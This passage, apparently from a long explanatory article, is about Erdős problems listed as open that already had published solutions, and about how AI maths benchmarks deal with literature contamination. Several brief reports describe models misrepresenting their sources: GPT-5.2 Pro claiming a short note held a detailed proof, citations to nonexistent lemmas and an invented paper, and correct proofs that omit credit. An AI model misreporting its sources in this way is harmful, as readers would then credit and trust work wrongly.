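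| #397 | Equal products of central binomial coefficients | Chinese Olympiad selection test | 2012 | January 2026 | AI proof, then search |
| #481 | Repeated results from multiply-and-add rules | Klarner | 1982 | December 2025 or January 2026 | AI proof, then search |
| #511 | Number of large pieces of a polynomial's level set | Pommerenke | 1961 | September 2025 or later | Human proof, then search |
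| #515 | A path to infinity for an entire function | Lewis, Rossi and Weitsman | 1984 | October 2025 | AI search |
| #591 | Two-colouring pairs in an infinite ordering | Schipperus | 2010 | December 2025 | AI search |
| #659 | Points in the plane with few distances | Sheffer and Lund (blog post) | 2014 | December 2025 or January 2026 | AI proof, then search |
| #705 | Colouring unit-distance graphs without short loops | O'Donnell | 1999 | December 2025 | AI search |
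| #707 | Extending Sidon sets | Hall | 1947 | October 2025 | Human proof, then chance find |
| #897 | Functions that turn products into sums | Wirsing | 1981 | December 2025 or January 2026 | AI proof, then search |
| #935 | Powerful parts of products of consecutive numbers | Van Doorn (comment on the site) | 2025 | By 5 February 2026 | AI proof, then reader's report |
| #992 | Uneven spread of multiples of a number | Berkes and Philipp | 1994 | December 2025 | AI search |
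| #1026 | Rising and falling subsequences | Tidor, Wang and Yang | 2016 | December 2025 or January 2026 | AI-assisted proof, then search |
| #1043 | Shadows of a polynomial's level set | Pommerenke | 1961 | October 2025 | AI search |
| #1089 | Points needed to guarantee several distances | Bannai and Bannai | 1981 | December 2025 or January 2026 | AI proof, then search |
| #1105 | Colourings without rainbow loops or paths | Montellano-Ballesteros and Neumann-Lara; Yuan | 2005; 2021 | December 2025 | AI search |

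The table leaves out seven of the solutions that GPT-5 found in October, because Bubeck and colleagues give only the problem numbers. Including those seven as well as #737 and #1008, AI search found 17 of 27 earlier solutions. Most of these accounts come from people who were studying AI, so the count doesn't show that AI finds more old papers than people do. Nobody has published a similar list of the older solutions among the 111 changes that Quanta Magazine counted before September 2025.

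Other records confirm the new status in several cases. The January copy of the site's entry for #339 lists the answer to both questions as yes. Google DeepMind's Lean collection lists the answer to #1043 as no, and the site now labels #511 "disproved". Updates can take time, though, and the January copy of the entry for #705 still omitted O'Donnell's full result, which Aletheia had cited in December but which Feng and colleagues did not make public until 29 January.

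When an AI proof led people to an older paper, it isn't obvious whether to credit the proof or the paper for the change of status, since either would have been enough to close the problem. But readers usually looked for the older paper only after someone had announced the proof.

The same thing happens without AI, as with #511. For a monic polynomial *f*, the set where |*f*(*z*)| < 1 can have several separate pieces. The problem is whether, for any fixed length greater than 1, there is a limit on how many pieces can be longer than that, whatever the degree of *f*. In *Many Lemniscates with large diameter*, a preprint from September 2025, Huang showed that there is no such limit. The proof uses capacity, the measure of size that Pommerenke used to answer #1043. A set with a capacity of at most 1 can consist of many separate long pieces, and a classical theorem of Hilbert then gives a polynomial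 whose corresponding set closely follows those pieces.

Bloom's site had listed #511 as unsolved. Huang posted the preprint before discovering that Pommerenke had already solved the problem. Huang then added a note calling the result an independent rediscovery and decided not to submit the preprint to a journal. Pommerenke's solution is in the same 1961 paper that GPT-5 identified as the source for #1043.

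### The site's totals over the same period

Between January 2026 and Quanta Magazine's count in August, the number of solved problems rose by 82, from 483 to 565. The number of open problems fell by only 44, to 652, because Bloom added 38 problems in that time.

The list grew even faster in the months Howlett wrote about. Between 31 October and the January count, the solved total rose by 63, but Bloom added 74 problems, so the number of open problems rose by 11.

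Over the longer period from September 2025 to 17 October 2026, the solved total rose by 224. About a quarter of this came from 54 problems whose solutions were already known when Bloom added them. Another 177 changes moved existing listings to solved, while six moved listings out of that category and one problem left the list. Willems counts 336 of the 576 solved problems as proved, 139 as disproved and 101 as settled in some other way. The number of unsolved problems hardly changed, rising from 640 to 645.

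## Why published solutions went unnoticed and what that shows about the mathematical literature

Most of the earlier solutions to Erdős problems were in ordinary journals, books and theses, and specialists knew some of them well. For example, O'Donnell's thesis on #705 drew attention in its field, and Guy's book on unsolved problems cites Hall's paper, which answers #707. In cases like these, people still knew the theorem but had not connected it with the question on Bloom's site.

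Erdős's papers "were scattered", Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University told Quanta Magazine. An institute in Hungary had collected scans of many of them, but nobody had collected all the problems. A mathematician whose theorem solved one of those problems in 1985 therefore had no easy way to find that out. Sawhney and Sellke write in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues that the solutions are often just as scattered, and that mathematicians have spent a "non-trivial amount of futile effort" on problems that someone had already solved.

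### The causes

The known cases have at least eight different causes.

| Cause | Example | Can a keyword search find the solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Different vocabulary | #339 is about sums of "distinct elements", which specialists call "restricted addition" | Yes, if the searcher knows the specialists' term |
| A more general theorem | Schipperus's theorem on ordinals includes #591 as one case | It can find the paper, but a reader has to recognise the case |
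| A side remark | Bannai and Bannai answered #1089 in a remark in a 1981 paper | Only if it covers the full text and the remark uses the expected words |
| Another language | The main work behind the answer to #1043 is in German | Only with German search terms |
| A thesis or unpublished work | O'Donnell solved #705 in his doctoral thesis | Yes, if the thesis is online |
| An uninformative title | Szemerédi solved #490 in "On a problem of P. Erdős" | Yes, if it covers more than titles |
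| A misstated question | The site's version of #75 lacked a condition that Erdős had intended | No, because the searcher has the wrong question |
| An answer older than the question | Hall disproved #707 in 1947, and Erdős first posed it in 1976 | Yes, if the searcher doesn't limit the dates |

Several causes often combine. The answer to #1043, for example, was also a side remark.

An answer published before Erdős posed the question is especially hard to find by following citations. People who search this way start from the paper in which he posed it and look through the papers that cite it, so they miss anything earlier. At least three of the known cases, #281, #333 and #707, are of this kind. The answer to #281 was even harder to find because Rogers never published his theorem himself. It seems to have appeared in print only on three pages of the 1966 book by Halberstam and Roth, and apparently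 not online.

Citations also fail when a later author does not know that Erdős asked the question, as seems to have happened with #515 and #1089.

When a solution is missed because it uses different vocabulary, has an uninformative title, appears in a thesis or is written in a foreign language, a search with the right words would usually find it. Those words are hard to guess, and guessing them is the work a language model most directly replaces.

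When the answer follows from a general theorem, the paper may contain no phrase that matches the question. Someone has to recognize the question as a special case of the theorem, or supply a missing step, as GPT-5 did for #750. These inferences were short, but a search engine that only matches words cannot make them, and a person can make them only after opening the right paper.

If a problem is misstated, a search can find an answer to the wrong question, as Aletheia did for #75. Feng and colleagues give #124 as another example. The flawed wording made #124 follow trivially from published results, so the mistake was easier to notice.

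Vocabulary can also produce false matches. Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia often confused two valid meanings of the same technical term because they had not given it the definitions on Bloom's site. For example, "convolution" can mean a way of combining sequences based on either addition or multiplication. A paper may therefore use the same words as the question but be about something else, so a reader has to check the definitions as well as the theorem.

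### Obscurity and difficulty

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". They judge that the right expert could easily have answered any of them, with the possible exception of #1051. They put some of the four apparently new solutions at the level of student exercises, given the existing literature. They also find it plausible that people discovered the four solutions years ago, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but did not think them important enough to publish.

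Nine of the problems had already been solved, so mathematical difficulty cannot explain why they were still listed as open. They may still have been hard to solve. O'Donnell needed a doctoral thesis to solve #705, although an expert who knew that work could have settled the problem in a minute.

"Obscurity" can mean that few people had worked on a problem or that few people knew about its solution. Tao has mostly emphasised the first. According to The Decoder's summary of his comments, if AI solves a problem that sat on a list for 50 years, it is more likely that nobody had ever really tried to solve it than that it had "resisted all human efforts" for that long.

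That cannot be the explanation for #707, because Erdős kept repeating the question and offered a large prize for it. The case shows that a published answer can go unnoticed even when the question is famous. It is not a counterexample to what Feng and colleagues wrote, because Aletheia did not resolve #707.

The results also reflect a strong selection effect, because a literature search can succeed only on problems that someone has already solved. Suppose that 50 of 700 listed problems have published solutions. The other 650 might be extremely hard, or they might be easy problems that nobody has tried. A search would find the same solutions in both cases, so we cannot infer from its results how hard the remaining problems are.

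AI proofs have their own selection effect, because a model is more likely to solve an easier problem. According to The Decoder, Tao said that solutions found mostly by AI are simple partly because of how people use it. An automated system can try hundreds of obscure problems with little effort, and many of these have straightforward solutions.

Feng and colleagues' conclusion is therefore convincing for the 13 problems Aletheia answered, the only group they apply it to. We can infer almost nothing from it about the other 687, some of which, such as #90, were certainly difficult. Finding out how many of the rest were obscure would require measuring how much work people had put into each one, for example by counting published attempts.

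### How many solutions were hidden

The October sweep found ten published solutions among about 700 listings, and Google DeepMind's December run led to eight more. Aletheia itself cited five of those eight. The eight do not include the comment van Doorn posted after the October sweep.

These counts are a lower bound, because neither sweep could show that the remaining problems had no published solution. Cases found in other ways, including #330 and #434, bring the total to at least 28. That is about one in 25 listings, compared with one in 70 for the October sweep alone.

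The later finds also make it possible to put a limit on how complete the October sweep was. At least 11 problems that were presumably listed as open at the time already had earlier solutions that GPT-5 did not report:

- #333, #397, #591, #659, #705 and #992, which came to light through the December run
- #281, #481, #707, #897 and #1026, which came to light in other ways

GPT-5 therefore found at most 10 of the 21 solutions, slightly less than half. Any further solution that turns up will lower this share. Some of the other 11 were hard to find, though, such as the school competition problem that matched #397.

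A method ecologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate of the total number of overlooked solutions. They fish a pond twice, without putting the first catch back, and see how much smaller the second catch is. The October finds correspond to the first catch because they were no longer on the open list in December.

Suppose there were *N* hidden solutions in October, and each sweep found the same share *p* of those that remained. The first sweep would find *pN* of them and the second *p*(1 − *p*)*N*. If these numbers are 10 and 8, dividing the second by the first gives 1 − *p* = 0.8. Each sweep then found 20% of what was there, and *N* is 50. The answer depends heavily on which December finds we count:

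| December finds counted | Number | Share found by each sweep | Hidden solutions in October | Left after both sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that Aletheia cited | 5 | 50% | 20 | 5 |
| Only problems that were very likely on the site in October | 6 | 40% | 25 | 9 |
| All with earlier solutions from before October | 8 | 20% | 50 | 32 |

The estimate of 20 is too low, because 21 cases are already known. An estimate of 50 would be about 7% of the listings.

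None of these figures is reliable, because the two sweeps worked differently. Aletheia could lead people to an old paper by proving the result first, which would make the second catch too large and the estimate too high. But the first sweep probably took the easiest finds, which would make the estimate too low. With numbers this small, one or two extra finds also change the result a lot. The evidence supports a total of at least a few dozen but does not give a useful upper limit.

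### A forgotten identity in linear algebra

Mathematicians had looked at the Erdős problems, at least briefly, and still missed solutions to a few dozen of them. This suggests that the rest of the literature also contains many results that people need and cannot find. Sawhney and Sellke point out that the literature is much broader than any one mathematician can know. They add that mathematicians often have to search another field for a theorem "which surely exists" without knowing how people in that field would state it.

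*Eigenvectors from eigenvalues* (Denton, Parke and colleagues, 2019) provides good independent evidence that published results can go unnoticed even in a central subject. It traces the history of a formula in linear algebra, the study of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Scientists and engineers of all kinds use linear algebra. Tao is one of the paper's four authors.

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix does so. For a large class of matrices, including all symmetric ones, the formula gives the size of each component of an eigenvector using only the eigenvalues of the matrix and those of the smaller matrix left after deleting one row and the matching column.

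For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1, −1), (1, 3, 1) and (−1, 1, 3) has eigenvalues 0, 3 and 4. Deleting the first row and column leaves a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose eigenvalues are 2 and 4. To find the first component of the eigenvector for 0, subtract each eigenvalue of the smaller matrix from 0 and multiply the results. Then do the same with the other two eigenvalues of the full matrix, and divide:

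(0 − 2)(0 − 4) / ((0 − 3)(0 − 4)) = 8/12 = 2/3.

This is the square of the first component when the eigenvector has length 1. We can check it directly. The vector (2, −1, 1) is an eigenvector for 0 with squared length 6, and 2²/6 is also 2/3.

Denton, Parke and Zhang came across this formula in July 2019 while studying subatomic particles called neutrinos. They and Tao could not find it in the literature, so they posted it as a preprint that August. They later found a version by Jacobi from 1834 and the first explicit statement in a 1966 paper by Thompson. Others had rediscovered it about half a dozen times, in fields ranging from numerical computing to chemistry.

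The preprint was widely discussed online, but for two months only one earlier source was reported, a paper from May of the same year. After a popular science article appeared in November, readers reported many more. The final survey includes about 50 references with some variant of the formula. Seven years before the preprint, someone had asked on a forum for mathematicians whether such a formula existed. Nearly 10,000 people viewed the question, but the answers produced only a related identity.

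Denton and colleagues suggest that the formula was overlooked for reasons similar to those behind the missed solutions on the Erdős list. Most authors had used the formula as a step towards something else, so they seldom mentioned it in a title, abstract or introduction. It had no standard name or notation, and words like "eigenvalue" are too common to search for. A few authors even proved it again when a work they cited already contained it. People who use linear algebra also tend to learn it from textbooks, and very few textbooks included the formula.

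Denton and colleagues wrote about this case because its history was so unusual. It shows that a useful result can remain little known for decades, but a single case chosen for being unusual cannot show how often this happens.

### Why the Erdős problems may be unusual

Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most Erdős problems are "individual problems" whose solutions do not necessarily have broader implications, which is a reason not to generalise from Bloom's list. The solution to an obscure problem often goes unnoticed because it is rarely worth submitting to a journal, and later papers rarely cite it. By contrast, people who use a theorem with important consequences keep citing and teaching it, so others have many ways to come across it.

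The history of the eigenvector formula weakens this argument somewhat. The formula was useful, and several papers containing it were cited, but the citations formed separate groups with few links between them. It was also easy to derive from standard facts, so someone who needed it could prove it again faster than they could find it. Results that are hard to prove are probably less likely to be overlooked, since people have more reason to look for an existing proof.

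Feng and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in their experience, it is "very unusual" for people's results to duplicate earlier work in this way. They think it happened so often with AI solutions to Erdős problems partly because the solutions were too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them. This is the judgement of a large group of researchers, but they give no count to support it.

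People working on the same list have also duplicated earlier results. Tao did so with #987, Huang with #511, and Alexeev and Mixon with #707. This suggests that duplication depends more on the type of problem than on who solves it, which fits Sutherland's explanation better than the idea that AI is especially prone to repeating known work. However, nobody has compared how often people and AI systems duplicate known results.

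Withdrawn papers give a rough idea of how often authors admit that they duplicated a known result. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of automated ways to check whether a theorem is new, searched the authors' stated reasons for withdrawing about 2,600 mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv. Phrases such as "result was already known" turned up for 33 papers, or about 1.3%. Of the 26 suitable for further analysis, only 12 named the earlier work.

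This supports Feng and colleagues only weakly. The 1.3% is a share of withdrawn papers, not of all papers, and it includes only duplicates that the author described in one of the expected phrases. It excludes papers that an author left up with a note added, as Huang did for #511. It also excludes duplicates that nobody has noticed, which are the ones that would show whether the wider literature has the same problem.

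The estimate of at least 4% is the share of supposedly open Erdős problems that already had answers, not the share of all theorems that mathematicians have lost track of. It also depends on how well people maintain the list. The 2018 edition of Hayman's collection, which includes updates from specialists, recorded the answer to Erdős problem #515, but Bloom's much younger site still listed the problem as open seven years later. A search of Hayman's problems might therefore find far fewer forgotten solutions, even though many of the relevant papers are the same.

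## Later in 2026: checking that a problem is open before testing AI on it

At least one in 25 of the problems Bloom listed as open in October 2025 already had a published solution. Anyone who tests AI on problems listed as open therefore has to consider that a model may look up or remember the answer instead of working it out. In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao spoke of "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature". In the worst case, the whole solution is in the model's training data. In milder cases, the model recombines known results and techniques, as mathematicians also do, and this can be real research.

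### First Proof: questions with unpublished answers

AI had become so good at searching the literature, eleven mathematicians explain in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), that it was hard to tell searching from problem-solving. To avoid this problem, they released ten questions from their own research whose answers they had never made public. They had solved each one in about five pages or less, and they kept the solutions encrypted until 13 February.

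Before the release, the researchers tested about 20 questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. They kept a question only if the AI found no earlier answer that they hadn't known about. People had been posting this kind of negative search on Bloom's site. The researchers also turned off the option to share their chats for training, although Google still kept the text for at least three days and OpenAI for 30.

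Despite these precautions, part of one answer was already online. Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal in 2014, had posted a note on his homepage with a very short sketch of the proof. He overlooked it when he chose his question, and people soon found it in an archived copy of the site. The screening rule covered only answers the mathematicians did not know about, and Hairer had written this one himself.

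Hairer's question concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution from quantum field theory that describes a random field in three dimensions. He asked whether the same events still have probability zero after we add the same smooth function, one that isn't zero everywhere, to every possible outcome. They do for an ordinary bell curve, however far we shift it, but not for the Φ⁴₃ measure, where some event is certain before the shift and has probability zero afterwards.

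Hairer and Jacopo Peroni prove this by examining the field at finer and finer resolutions *N*. They compute a quantity that, for the original field, grows more slowly than (log *N*)^γ for any γ above 1/2. Shifting the field adds a term that grows at least as fast as log *N*. Dividing the quantity by (log *N*)^γ, with γ between 1/2 and 1, therefore gives a result that tends to 0 for the original field and grows without limit for the shifted one.

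In a test on 4 or 5 February, GPT-5.2 Pro simply quoted Hairer's note and claimed that it contained a detailed proof. A model that found the note could therefore give the right answer without showing that it could prove anything. In another attempt, a model reasoned correctly from a false statement about the measure and so reached the wrong answer.

Tamara Kolda's question was about filling gaps in large data tables with several dimensions. The best AI solution was correct and needed less computation than her own. Knowing that language models often reproduce existing work, she searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found the main idea in a 2016 paper, which the model had not cited. She knew what to search for because she had read the AI's solution. Similarly, people had often found the old paper on an Erdős problem only after reading an AI proof.

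Other questions were unpublished but close to published work:

- Joe Kileel's question was the fourth-order version of a theorem he had published with two colleagues in 2024 for the third-order case. He thought a model that found and understood the paper would have "a warm-start".
- Andrew Blumberg's own proof, like those the models attempted, followed the outline of an earlier paper by Hill and Yarnall. Some attempts cited lemmas that did not exist, and one cited an invented paper.
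- Several answers to Lauren Williams's question replaced it with a similar one that she and two colleagues had already solved.

Keeping an answer private stops a model from copying it, but the model can still use a related theorem or someone else's solution that the questioner has never seen. Abouzaid and colleagues accepted that models might use related theorems, since they let them use the internet, as a working mathematician would.

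### Scoring attribution separately

The February questions were an informal experiment without official grades. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how the project became a formal benchmark between March and June. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, considering correctness, novelty and the accuracy of citations. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed.

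The organisers again used unpublished problems for the next round, in October, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Under the rules in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees separately scored each solution's correctness, exposition and attribution, without knowing which system had written it. Attribution means crediting the existing work that a solution relies on, so a correct proof could score badly on attribution if it left out its sources.

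According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations, so at least three of the correct solutions lacked them. ProofCouncil, software that combines GPT-6 Astra with other models, solved nine problems and cited the literature adequately in seven solutions. It cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

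*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that three of the five systems, including these two, had web search switched on. They could have searched for their sources, so lack of access does not explain most of the missing citations. However, the organisers found that the leading models cited the literature much better than before.

A poor attribution score does not show whether a model reproduced a proof from memory or worked it out without knowing the source. The same was unclear for Aletheia's rediscoveries. Referees can also miss an older source if they don't know it.

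### FrontierMath Erdős: choosing 68 conjectures

Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark for AI because the problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. Counting solved problems gives a forgotten exercise the same weight as a famous conjecture. In August 2026 he nevertheless helped Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, build a benchmark from the site, and he chose the problems himself to address this objection.

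From the 652 problems then open, he picked those he considered the most difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. He also avoided problems whose solution would immediately settle another on the list. He calls the choice very personal, and it favours his own interests. For example, seven of the problems are about Sidon sets.

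The result was 68 conjectures from 65 problems. Three of the conjectures each give one possible answer, 5, 6 or 7, to the question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model must prove or disprove it in Lean.

Adamczewski and Bloom argue that a model cannot copy the solution to an open problem, because nobody has published a complete one. But a problem the site lists as open may already have a published solution. Bloom's choice of problems reduces this risk, because most of them have had a great deal of attention in recent decades, and specialists would probably have noticed a solution. They could still have missed one, as Hall's answer to #707 went unnoticed for decades even though that problem was famous.

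To deal with solutions that appear after August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom propose removing any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends, then comparing all models on those that remain. If an old paper containing a solution turned up later, the same rule would presumably remove that conjecture for every model, because the paper would predate the end of their training data.

The models also work without internet access, but they can consult a stored copy of 476,000 mathematics papers from arXiv, none later than 2022. They can therefore look up established methods but not recent solutions. The collection would be a poor way to check whether a problem is open, because many of the forgotten solutions to Erdős problems, such as Pommerenke's 1961 paper, appeared in journals before arXiv existed.

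In the first official test, each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, #74 and #126, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra also solved #1, #548 and #571.

A yes to problem #74, the $250 question about almost-bipartite graphs, would have settled #750. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no. If *f* grows slowly enough, every graph in which any *n* points can be made bipartite by deleting at most *f*(*n*) lines needs at most three colours. The argument seems to work when *f*(*n*) is about log *n*/log log *n*. This does not settle #750, because a graph can have the large independent sets required there without meeting the stricter condition in #74.

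All six attempts at #74 succeeded, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom think they contain three different arguments. This is weak evidence that the model had not memorised one unknown published proof, since it would then probably have given the same argument more often.

Problem #1 was probably the oldest open problem in the collection. Erdős worked on it in 1931, when he was 18. The problem is to find how small *N* can be if there are *n* whole numbers between 1 and *N* such that no two different subsets of them have the same sum. The powers of 2 always work. For *n* = 4 they are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which gives *N* = 8, but the set {3, 5, 6, 7} needs only *N* = 7. Erdős conjectured that *N* is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The best previous construction had an *N* of about 22% of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that *N* can be as small a fraction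 of 2^*n* as we like. The solution cost $405, so it did not count towards the official score.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. None of the models tested by then had training data from after June 2026, so they could not have learned any of the 17 solutions in training.

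### OpenFrontiers: hiding a solution that exists

A benchmark of unsolved problems cannot measure how well AI solves problems if the answers are already available somewhere. *OpenFrontiers*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, includes 110 problems that people or AI systems solved in 2026, along with 90 that are still open. The solved problems test rediscovery, which is whether a model can find a solution itself without access to the existing one. Forty of them are Erdős problems.

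The curators included a solved problem only if they could find no solution earlier than the recent one. Although they had compiled the list specifically for this purpose, an earlier version contained mistakes about which problems were open. When they rechecked it, they removed one problem because the literature already contained an answer, and another because someone had refuted its supposed solution. They also found that four of the "open" problems had been solved in 2026.

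They then tested seven models on 40 of the solved problems with three levels of access to other people's work. Each model had to write a Lean proof within three hours. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score at each level:

| Condition | What the model could consult | Solved by GPT-6.1 Sol, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | No outside sources | 7 |
| Frozen retrieval | Selected sites, limited to material public before 6 January 2026 | 5 |
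| Live web | The current web | 27 |

The January date is a week before the earliest evidence of a solution to any of the problems. For each search result, the test software checked the version of the page that existed before that date, because a page first posted in 2025 might have had a solution added later. The curators also replaced the problems' usual names with neutral labels and, in 47 files, rewrote comments that hinted at the answer.

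A model could still have learned a solution in training if a model from the same company had produced it, or if the solution appeared before the training data ended. Excluding problems with such solutions left only 15 of the 40 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which solved four of them closed-book.

Most of the improvement with live web access came from finding the published answer. Of the 181 successes across all models, 167 followed a visit to a page with the solution. For Erdős problem #152, none of the 28 attempts without the live web succeeded, but 11 of the 14 attempts with it did. In each of those 11, the model had first opened the problem's page or discussion thread, which linked to a Lean proof by a Google DeepMind agent.

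The live-web figure is also a rough indication of how often AI fails to use an existing answer, which Sawhney and Sellke could not measure in October 2025. All 40 problems had public solutions, but GPT-6.1 Sol did not solve 13 of them. The two tasks were different, though. These solutions were recent and 34 already had public Lean proofs, so they were much easier to find than a remark in a 1961 paper, but the model had to submit a working Lean proof, not just a reference.

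### Checking new results against the literature

More mathematicians now have to make the same checks for their own papers. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on arXiv from 1 March to 20 August 2026. Among papers where AI had made a substantive contribution, it counts 717 cases involving a named open problem. In 510 of these cases, the arXiv paper described the problem as fully resolved. Jin and colleagues used a language model to collect the descriptions and did not check the mathematics, so the 510 could include solutions that were already known.

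Over the same period, the share of papers whose authors reported using AI for literature and references rose from 0.6% in March to 4.3% in August. These figures are minimums, because authors do not always disclose such use.

Jiang and colleagues stress that a Lean proof cannot replace this check. Software can compare a new theorem with a collection of older ones, and a match is useful because a person can open the paper and confirm it. Finding no match shows only that the software did not recognise the theorem in that collection. For example, Rogers's theorem, which helped answer #281, seems to exist only in print, so a search of online papers could miss it however well the software compared the mathematics.

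The OpenFrontiers team was similarly cautious with its wider collection of 12,151 problem records. It marked 46% "unassessed" because the sources did not support a claim about the problems' current status. The label "open" means only that the source described the problem as open on a recorded date.

### New solutions to important problems

Most of the notable AI results of 2026 were not rediscoveries. One example is the unit distance problem (#90), which specialists had studied for decades before OpenAI's model settled it in May.

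In a large square grid of *n* points with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs at that distance. With spacing 1/5, each has 12, because we can travel distance 1 by moving five steps along one axis, or three steps along one and four along the other. That gives about 6*n* pairs. Choosing the spacing carefully as *n* grows can make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than any fixed multiple of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this, and the model found a counterexample.

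Adamczewski and Bloom call the solutions to #90, #146 and #183 a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research. All three problems were famous in their fields and many papers had been written about them, so an overlooked solution is unlikely. That does not show that every idea in the AI proofs was new. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem can be solved with a small change to existing methods, and that experts may need time to recognise this.

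The OpenFrontiers collection shows the same shift. According to the published solutions, AI supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 problems solved in 2026, and the curators had found no earlier solution to any of them.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including several of Erdős's. Bloom had called Weil's October 2025 post a misrepresentation, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he called the new results "big news" and rated them above the disproof of #90.
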